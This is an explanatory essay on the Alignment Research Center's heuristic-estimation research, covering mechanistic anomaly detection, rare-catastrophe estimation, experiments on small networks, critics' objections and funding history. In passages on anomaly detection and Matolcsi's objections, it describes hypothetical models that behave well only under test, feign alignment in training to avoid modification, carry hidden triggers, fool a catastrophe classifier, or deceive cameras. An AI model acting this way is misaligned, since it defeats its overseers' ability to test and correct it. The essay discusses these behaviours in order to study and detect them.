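Mathematicians can often make a good estimate of something they can't prove. One common way is to treat two facts as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence, and they credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012. They wanted a version precise enough for a computer to apply.

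### Counting solutions without checking them

One example is a puzzle with ten true-or-false variables and 20 conditions called clauses. Each clause mentions three different variables. One might be "x or y or z", which holds if at least one of the three is true. Another might include "not x". A solution is a setting of the variables that makes all 20 clauses hold. The problem is to estimate how many of the 1,024 possible settings are solutions.

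The clause "x or y or z" fails only when all three variables are false, so it rules out one eighth of the settings. Every other clause also rules out one eighth. If the clauses are independent, 20 of them leave (7/8)²⁰, or about 6.9%, of the 1,024 settings, which is about 71 solutions.

Suppose somebody points out that two of the clauses are (x or y or z) and (x or y or w). If the clauses were independent, both would hold in 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64 of the settings, or about 0.766. But they share x and y. Both clauses hold whenever x or y is true, which is 3/4 of the settings. When x and y are both false, the clauses hold only if z and w are both true, which adds 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct figure is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, or 0.8125. Using it instead of 0.766 raises the estimate from 71 solutions to about 75.

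Other connections lower the estimate. The clauses (x or y or z) and (not x or v or w) cannot both fail, because x would have to be both false and true. Each fails an eighth of the time, so both hold three quarters of the time. This correction alone would lower the estimate from 71 to about 69.

A computer could check all 1,024 settings. With 300 variables, it would have to check about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many, but the multiplication would be just as easy.

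The true count can differ from the estimate by chance, or because of a connection that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Roughly one in ln *N* of the numbers up to *N* is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs, which grows without limit. All the corrections they knew of together raise this estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, so it gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many of them unless the argument accounts for even numbers. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

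A heuristic estimate can go through several small corrections and still be completely wrong, which matters if somebody wants to use it to decide whether an AI system is safe. Fermat's last theorem is an example. For the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, assuming independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. A few simple corrections change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%, but there is no solution. For cubes, the method predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and there are none. Mathematicians eventually found that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. This discovery changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

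For a puzzle with randomly chosen clauses, the simple estimate is good, and averaged over all such puzzles it is exactly right. A neural network is harder because training has given it a lot of structure. Christiano and colleagues give an extreme version of this problem. Physicists can predict how a gas spreads by treating its molecules as independent, but the same method would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which life evolved.

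### What a heuristic estimator has to do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof shows the statement is true, shows it is false, or doesn't settle it. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a similar program for weaker arguments. It takes a quantity, such as the number of solutions to a puzzle, and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. It has to handle several arguments at once because none of them is final. If Alice gives a reason to expect more solutions and Bob gives a reason to expect fewer, the estimator should take both into account.

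They wanted an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a known number is that number.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If somebody can prove that a quantity is never negative, there is an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
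- Unless an argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties, though each sounds easy to satisfy. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, lacked only the property about proofs. It goes through a computation step by step, tracking averages, how pairs of quantities vary together, and more complicated relationships among three or more. It can't track every relationship, so it sets those it leaves out to zero.

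This can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Rounding up to zero would lose information and break the rule about sums. In this small case, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess for the missing covariance and gives an estimate of 0.42. For more complicated relationships, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient repair.

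ARC's researchers kept working on the list of requirements. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, includes a chapter on the rules about sums and proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A weather forecaster who knows that her forecasts of rain are usually ten percentage points too high should lower them, and something similar should hold for mathematical estimates. The paper leaves open how to state this requirement correctly.

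Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, although that would be an attractive property. Suppose three numbers are each either +1 or −1, and we have no evidence about which. The best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

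Someone who wanted a high estimate for the puzzle with 20 clauses could deliberately mention only the connections that raise it, and every argument would still be correct. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed such cherry-picking among the group's unsolved problems. In a safety test, a biased search for explanations could make a harmful model look safe.

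### Why ARC doesn't just take samples

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to try it many times. Suppose somebody checks 100 random settings of the puzzle and finds 20 solutions, when the original estimate predicts about seven. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that a fifth of all 1,024 settings are solutions, or about 205. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would count the 20 known solutions and keep its estimate of 6.9% for the other 924 settings, for a total of about 84.

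Sampling almost certainly gives the better answer here, and ARC would not dispute that. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a large sample is much more convincing than a heuristic argument, because sampling can't miss a key consideration. But sampling shows only that something is producing extra solutions. ARC's estimator should stay at 84 until it receives an argument that identifies the cause, such as a group of clauses that share variables.

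ARC calls this kind of prediction a mechanistic estimate. For a neural network, it means working out the network's behaviour from its weights and structure instead of running it on many inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In June 2026, the researcher Michael Winer gave a working rule on ARC's blog, that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole.

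This restriction makes sense for an AI system that might behave well only when it is being tested, though it seems odd for ordinary engineering. The test samples would all look good, but it would be wrong to assume that other cases are similar. A detailed enough account of how the system produces its answers might reveal the difference.

Christiano and colleagues suggested judging an explanation by how much surprise remains, both in the fact and in the explanation itself. A short argument that makes a strange fact look likely scores well. Checking all 1,024 settings one by one would prove how many are solutions, but it would score badly because it leaves 1,024 separate results that each just happened to come out that way.

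### From estimates to safer AI systems

Christiano and colleagues presented heuristic arguments as an alternative to both formal proof and interpretability research, which tries to make networks understandable to people. A proof about a large network may be impossible to find, and the network's workings may be too complicated for anyone to understand. A heuristic argument doesn't have to be certain or understandable to people. According to *Competing with sampling*, a progress update ARC published in November 2025, an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as a program can use it.

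One of the two main uses ARC has had in mind for heuristic arguments is mechanistic anomaly detection, the method Christiano proposed for the vault. It checks whether a model's output looks good for the usual reason.

For example, suppose people ask a language model whether at least one of two claims is true. In every training example, it answers "yes" because it represents the first claim as true. On a new question, it answers "yes" because of the second claim instead. A good detector should tell these two cases apart. Christiano suggested this test on the Alignment Research Center blog in late 2022, along with an easier one in which researchers secretly train a model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears.

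Christiano hoped the same method would catch a model that had its own goals and was accurate in training only to avoid being changed. Such a model's answers would depend on its beliefs about the world during training, but after release it might give false answers to pursue those goals. The false answers would come from a different process, even if they used many of the same parts of the network. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it, although Christiano admitted that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

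The other use is estimating the chance of a rare disaster. *Competing with sampling* describes a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose it labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million.

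*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock. Anyone who knows the first digit is 8 has only a tenth as many combinations to try.

The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same rare input triggers all three, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC would need an explanation that reliably includes such connections. Winer described the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A network's dangerous behaviour could come from interactions between its harmless parts, so it isn't enough for each piece to be simple.

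### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

These uses depend on explanations existing. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues discussed the possibility that "everything happens for a reason", meaning that every true mathematical statement has an argument that makes it at least plausible.

ARC later took the name "no-coincidence principle" from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed a similar pattern in the primes, which leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians later found a convincing reason, though they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann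 hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a mathematical conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that no two inputs produce the same output. In a circuit on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranges its inputs more or less at random, about 1,000 of those should produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit never produces such an output from these inputs, because it turns their final zeros into ones.

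ARC conjectured that every circuit with the property has some such reason. More exactly, it conjectured that a fast program can check explanations, accepting a fairly short one for each of these circuits but rejecting every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most experts believe is false. ARC's version allows the checker to be wrong about some circuits, much as a heuristic argument can be wrong.

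The conjecture could be false. Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Some facts are probably both strange and impossible to explain briefly. ARC's best answer is that an explanation can be much shorter than a proof, because it only has to make the fact unsurprising. ARC said it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

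Neural networks learn some facts from experience more than from mathematics. For example, a network may have learned from a huge number of chess games that a queen is worth several times as much as a pawn, and there may be no explanation of the exact ratio that is shorter than the games themselves. ARC has acknowledged that a good theory of explanations must handle such cases.

### A standard for good explanations

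Until 2025, ARC had no clear way to tell when a mechanistic estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling* proposed that the estimate should do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. ARC uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the claim that this is always possible.

Averaging a network's outputs on *k* random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of *V*/*k*, where *V* is the variance of the output. According to the principle, some mechanistic estimator has an error no larger than this and takes roughly as long to run. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, provided that the explanation is not much longer than the network's list of weights.

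For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might seem as if it should output 1 half the time, but actually do so 49% of the time. A sampler could detect the difference with about 10,000 samples. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, as the clauses did in the puzzle. If an explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens, for no deeper reason, to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation specifies which bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

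An "explanation" could have consisted of only the right answer. To close this loophole, the final version of ARC's principle tests the estimator on many different questions about the same network and averages the errors. The explanation has to be too short to list all the answers, so a good one must describe something more general.

ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because those networks have so much structure to explain. The principle requires only matching sampling because some quantities are effectively random, and no amount of understanding would help much in estimating them.

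For practical use, somebody also has to find the explanation. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds a second process that tracks a network during training and gradually builds an explanation of it. This process should use no more compute than the training, up to a constant factor. If the two used the same amount, producing a model with its explanation would take twice the compute of training alone, which *Competing with sampling* calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

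By then ARC had methods for some random networks and other simple cases, but not for realistic trained models. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* includes an algorithm that estimates how many solutions a random puzzle with three-variable clauses has, like the one in the example above.

### The plan in 2026 and its two bets

Winer's June 2026 account combines these ideas into a plan for training an AI system. Developers would watch for new structure in the model during training and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would use the estimator to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. In principle, they could do this without seeing a catastrophic output.

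ARC would still need estimators that work for many kinds of network and for realistic inputs that no simple formula describes, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT. It would also need a way to find structure during training, and what Winer calls "something to align to", a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world as good or bad.

That last requirement could be the hardest to meet. In the 2025 version of the plan, a program classified outputs as catastrophic or not, and ARC recognised that a more capable model might learn to fool it. Even an excellent estimate of how often the program would flag an output would then be of little use. Anomaly detection was supposed to deal with this problem, but it is now optional, so more depends on getting the scoring function right.

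When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he said its research rested mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He thought this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that people can find such explanations for neural networks with a reasonable amount of effort, which he thought less likely than not.

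He hoped that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it. Mathematicians can usually explain by hand the patterns they discover by hand. Computers produce a network's abilities by gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, so perhaps a similar search could also find the explanations.

One reason to doubt this is that training might hide structure in a network, much as multiplication hides prime factors. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Somebody who watched the multiplication would already know the primes, though, which is a good argument for ARC's plan to build explanations during training instead of searching for them afterwards.

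Christiano put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. A backup plan with a 10% chance of success can be worth funding, as Daniel Dewey argued about MIRI's research in 2017.

### MIRI's logical induction

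MIRI had worked on a closely related problem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, sets out the method that impressed Open Philanthropy's new reviewer in 2017. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. If the share for every claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 cost 20 cents, a trader could make money by selling those shares, since only about a tenth of them would pay out. A set of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy that risks only limited losses can make unlimited profits from it. To construct one, Garrabrant and colleagues combined possible traders into a single "supertrader",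 adding more of them each day, and chose prices at which it would not trade. They proved that such a market learns patterns in mathematics, often gives good probabilities long before a proof is available, and comes to trust its own reasoning.

ARC's researchers knew this work well. Christiano had written about probabilities for mathematical statements in 2014, and the 2022 paper discusses logical induction. Both groups wanted sensible degrees of belief in mathematical statements whose truth is already determined. Both began by listing the properties that good beliefs should have, then looked for an algorithm that would produce beliefs with those properties.

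| | Logical induction | Heuristic estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A growing stock of proved statements | Arguments about a particular quantity |
| Reason to change a probability | Earlier predictions did well or badly | An argument reveals a connection |
| Result when published | An algorithm, with proofs that it works | Six desired properties and no algorithm with all of them |
| Main purpose | To understand good reasoning with limited time | To explain and predict trained networks |

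A logical inductor given a long series of puzzles like the one with 20 clauses might set poor prices at first. But a trader who used the (7/8)²⁰ rule would keep making money, so the prices would eventually follow the rule. A heuristic estimator is supposed to use the rule as soon as somebody presents the argument, even for the first puzzle. Christiano and colleagues thought that logical induction might help researchers judge a proposed estimator but could not serve as one.

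For AI safety, a developer needs an answer about a particular model before releasing it, but the guarantees for logical induction mostly concern the long run. ARC's matching sampling principle sets a standard for any amount of computing time, and researchers can test on an actual network whether a method meets it. MIRI had no comparable test on the networks companies were training.

ARC's and MIRI's programmes were more similar in 2022. Most of the examples in ARC's paper came from number theory and other mathematics, and the paper discussed machine learning mainly in a short appendix. ARC had a clearer idea than MIRI of how its theory might apply to neural networks, but had not yet shown that it would.

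ARC has since moved towards MIRI's questions in one respect. In its 2021 report on ELK, ARC set aside several philosophical problems until a concrete case required an answer. In its 2026 plan, it calls for a precise mathematical function that specifies which outcomes are good, even if that function would be too slow to use. This is the kind of foundational problem that interested MIRI.

The biggest difference in content is that ARC now has a standard it can test on neural networks. ARC adopted this standard in 2025, after the two-year term of Open Philanthropy's last published grant had ended, so the standard can't have been the reason for either grant. In 2022, Open Philanthropy could only have been responding to ARC's aims, early work and people.

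## Experiments on ARC's methods and criticism of the agenda

In October 2024, a month before Open Philanthropy's last published grant to ARC ran out, ARC researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which tested ARC's ideas on small language models. They fed the models eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and snippets of code, and tried to estimate the very low probability that a model would produce a particular word or symbol.

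One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for that search. Another approach, closer to ARC's theory, runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits its final internal activity into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations, a few of which may produce the rare output.

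Importance sampling, which searches for the rare output, had lower error than the independence method, which treats the parts as independent, and both did better than guessing the same probability every time. On an error score where lower is better, guessing scored 6.5 for one model, the independence method scored 3.8, and two versions of importance sampling scored 3.3 and 2.2. For another model, the scores were 6.9 for guessing, 4.9 for independence and 3.2 for both versions of importance sampling. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi (2025), who was working at ARC when the study came out, called this a negative result for ARC's own methods.

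Importance sampling isn't enough for ARC's purposes, because a capable AI system might misbehave only on inputs that nobody can find. But researchers who work with trained language models still rely on sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to guide sampling towards the rare event.

### Random networks

ARC got much better results on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gave simple networks random weights and random inputs, and predicted the average of each output from the weights alone. They used cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 method of tracking averages and relationships step by step.

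The main networks had 256 neurons in each layer. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had roughly a thousandth of the error of ordinary sampling for the same number of calculations. With four, the best versions did 10 to 100 times better than sampling. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

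Wu and colleagues also proved that their method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width of the network. Running a network of width *n* on one input takes about *n*² steps, and getting the typical error down to ε takes about 1/ε² inputs, so sampling takes about *n*²/ε² steps. Their method takes about *n*/ε² steps. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and only when the required error is small enough.

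Deeper networks are harder to handle because the method makes approximations at every layer and the errors build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is their width, and *K* is the size of the largest group of neurons whose relationships the method tracks. If *K* is 3, doubling the depth makes this limit eight times larger, and doubling the width makes it eight times smaller.

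The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. The researchers changed the final step of a network so that it output 1 when a value rose above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the small probability of exceeding the threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. For an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000, a sample of 5,695 inputs would usually contain no examples, and a single example would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The method's typical error at that probability was under 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 1 in 57 million.

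These networks were still random, though, so they had no learned behaviour to explain. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. That worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights and each step of training makes the weights less random.

### AlgZoo: tiny networks that have learned something

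In January 2026 ARC released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models have billions. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of these networks in detail. Each is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the correct answer is the third position.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC could explain |
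|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Everything, with far less computation than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, about as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the parts, but not the accuracy |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible pairs of inputs into six regions. In each region, the network multiplies each number by a fixed weight and compares the results. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network makes a mistake only when the two numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

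Checking every region is impractical for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for recognisable parts. It found neurons that compute the largest number in the list with one number left out. This is useful because the result changes only when the number left out is the largest. For 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it needed 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16. ARC understood roughly five of those 16, and most of the rest had too many connections to separate.

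ARC therefore had a good idea of how somebody could solve the task, but not of why this network solves it 95.3% of the time. It challenged other researchers to estimate that accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling can, and said that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough.

In August 2026, in the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He was probably talking about general methods that a computer could apply to any network, which would be consistent with the table, because ARC's researchers worked out the two smaller cases largely by hand. A commenter replied that they had already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter kept the code private, so outsiders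 can't check the claim.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC also invited outsiders to improve on its methods for random networks. It ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, and offered $150,000 in prizes over two main rounds. Contestants wrote programs that received a network's weights and estimated the average activity of each neuron in its last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed computing budget.

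The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods broke down in deep networks, but it still "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first round, held over the summer of 2026, used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey of the entries, contestant jamesrahenry (2026) explains that many strong entries replaced random inputs with about 66,000 carefully spaced ones. In one team's tests, ordinary random sampling had 2.36 times the error of this kind of spacing. AIcrowd removed the top two entries on the public leaderboard, whose scores no published technique could explain.

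The same team wrote a program that estimated the averages from the weights without sampling. On 30 test networks, it had 77% less error than a version of ARC's published method, but about eight times the error of well-spaced sampling. That version of ARC's method therefore had about 35 times the error of well-spaced sampling on those networks.

That comparison is a little unfair to the mechanistic methods, because they used much less computation. The team counted about half a billion operations for its program, while one of the strong sampling entries used about 180 billion. Mechanistic methods may therefore still be worth using when computation is limited. But contestants had no good way to make them more accurate by using more computation, because the amount needed grows quickly as the relationships being tracked become more complicated. The team did reduce the final error by about 18%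 when it used a mechanistic calculation of the early layers to correct its sampling.

These results count against ARC's optimism about deep networks, since many people had both the weights and a financial incentive. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, ARC's claim that some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling, because contestants may have failed to find the right method in a few months.

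For the second round, ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture about errors is right, the limit on the squared error for *K* = 3 became 512 times smaller. The change makes sense if the aim is to develop mechanistic methods, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 across the two rounds for the ideas that most improved ARC's understanding. The change also makes the second round an easier test of ARC's approach, so a win for a mechanistic method there would not cancel out the first result. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

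### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in it. He set out his reasons, with ARC's support, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) and two further posts. The 2025 posts came out before most of the work on random networks, and ARC has since changed its mind on several of the points he raised. A detailed reply from 2026 appears to be Christiano's, since its author mentions being back at ARC.

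Matolcsi was most worried about what he called empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nobody could work out those events from the model's weights. An explanation of the model therefore has to include some facts as assumptions. But if one of them is "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", the explanation assumes what a safety test is supposed to check. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume. One ARC researcher first hoped to avoid the problem, then conceded in the comments that no realistic use of the theory could avoid it.

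In the 2026 reply, Christiano distinguishes facts about the data from the network's computation. ARC would learn these facts, preferring simple ones, and would have to explain everything the network does with them. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little space in a model, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC no longer makes an exception for learned facts about chess, such as the value of a queen. This answer is much clearer than the one Matolcsi had in 2025, but it requires ARC to explain all of a network's computation, which it can't yet do for a network with 432 parameters.

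He also asked how a search for explanations would allocate its computing time. Suppose a model represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the part of the model responsible for deceiving people. ARC now thinks it can mostly avoid this problem, because it wants a single explanation of the whole network. An estimator with more computing time could then work out finer details as needed. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn, and it plans to learn those that help predict how well the AI system does its task.

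This is harder when other people or machines are involved. An AI system guarding a diamond might hire guards, and the natural explanation of its success would be that the guards are competent and want to do their job. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is an explanation of the same form, and it fits an honest system and a thief equally well. Christiano agrees that there is a danger if an AI system builds another one to do its work. He answers that ARC is trying to align the systems people build now, and can't promise that those systems will align the ones they build later. This limit is reasonable for a research programme, but it leaves some of Matolcsi's problem unsolved.

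ARC wants to build its explanation while a model trains, but a company might only be adjusting a model it had trained years earlier. Matolcsi's impression was that ARC might then have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he doubted that a detector could tell a new kind of theft from a new kind of defence. If a robber sends tiny robots to steal a diamond and the AI system guarding it shoots them down with its own, the diamond is safe, but the alarm goes off because the reason it is safe is unusual. ARC's researchers agreed that such false alarms would happen but expected fewer than he did.

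Their proposed remedy relies on faked scenes being fragile. If the system carries out only half of an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but all the cameras will agree. If it carries out only half of a plan to deceive the cameras, one may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but pointed out that it fails if the robber is attacking the cameras too, because half of an honest defence would then leave some cameras unprotected and their pictures would also disagree. ARC had no answer to this case and still hasn't solved the problem, though the objection matters less now that anomaly detection is optional.

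Matolcsi's hardest case for estimating rare disasters is an AI system that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can compute those factors today, so the trigger has almost no chance of appearing in any realistic set of test inputs, and even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to guide training. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method. Its 2026 work on random networks answers part of a broader complaint, that ARC's methods for rare events had never beaten a simple alternative. They now have, but only on untrained networks with inputs that follow a simple formula.

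Finally, Matolcsi doubted that every mathematical pattern has a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture says that certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple reason for it to be true. He thought it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on such a reason existing.

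David Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. His view deserves weight because few outsiders have spent as much time on the plan, but he wrote that he never fully understood what Christiano and Mark Xu had in mind. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he concluded that either the research direction was unsound or he was still missing some of the basics after more than a year. If someone working on the theory full-time couldn't tell which was true, a grantmaker would have little chance of working it out from a proposal.

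### Christiano's odds and the value of a test

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he thought there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. ARC's work is mainly meant for that situation. Given a roughly 10% chance that the work would fully succeed, he estimated that ARC's efforts over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

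He also described one of the main arguments against working at ARC, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and a takeover may happen because developers apply them badly. Someone who finds this more likely could reasonably fund work on improving the methods that developers already use.

Christiano's 10% estimate is a personal judgement about an organisation he runs. His claim about failure is easier to check. If ARC's bet is wrong, he sees "a significant probability" that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. He said ARC was prepared to give up on a method if the compute it needed grew faster than the compute needed to train the network. In his reply to Matolcsi, he added that ARC could no longer excuse a failure in a purely computational system by calling the result an empirical regularity.

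With AlgZoo, a funder can ask for a simple test of a method's accuracy. ARC or anyone else can take the 432-parameter network, add random noise to its weights to make many slightly different versions, and compare the method's errors with those of sampling for the same amount of computation. A grantmaker can see which is more accurate without understanding the method. Open Philanthropy had no such test in 2016, when its reviewers could check MIRI's proofs but not whether the results mattered.

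The test would also let a funder commit less money at once. At ARC's 2024 rate of spending, a three-year grant covering all its costs would be about $9 million. A funder who paid for one year and stopped after a clear failure would save $6 million of that. The year of funding would still have one benefit, because other researchers would know not to repeat the attempt.

Passing the test would show much less than failing it might, because a method that works on 432 parameters could be useless on a language model. Failure can be ambiguous too, since ARC can always argue that a better method exists but hasn't been found. Matolcsi suggested a more demanding standard, saying he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that explained several networks trained on different tasks. A funder could agree with ARC on such a target before making a grant, so that neither could make the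 test easier later.

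## Theory funding after 2020: MIRI, ARC and newer groups

MIRI received its last known general-support grant from Open Philanthropy in early 2020. By the end of that year, its leaders had lost hope in their main research. In May 2021, MIRI received two cryptocurrency gifts that were together worth more than all four of Open Philanthropy's grants combined. It still had money for theoretical research when it closed its agent-foundations team in 2024, and it ended that year with enough in reserve to operate for two more years.

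### The research that MIRI kept secret

The research that failed at MIRI in 2020 was mostly the newer work it had started in 2017, not agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares had been most excited about an attempt to find new foundations for building AI that people could align, ones that did not depend on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The project was going slowly, and he couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so it was better to drop a project that was too slow to affect the first systems as capable as people and try something else.

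MIRI did not publish this work by default, so outside funders had little to review. This made it hard for MIRI to provide the stronger case or impressive results that Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 it would probably need to see. MIRI may have shown some of the work to the committee that set the later grants, but neither organisation has said so.

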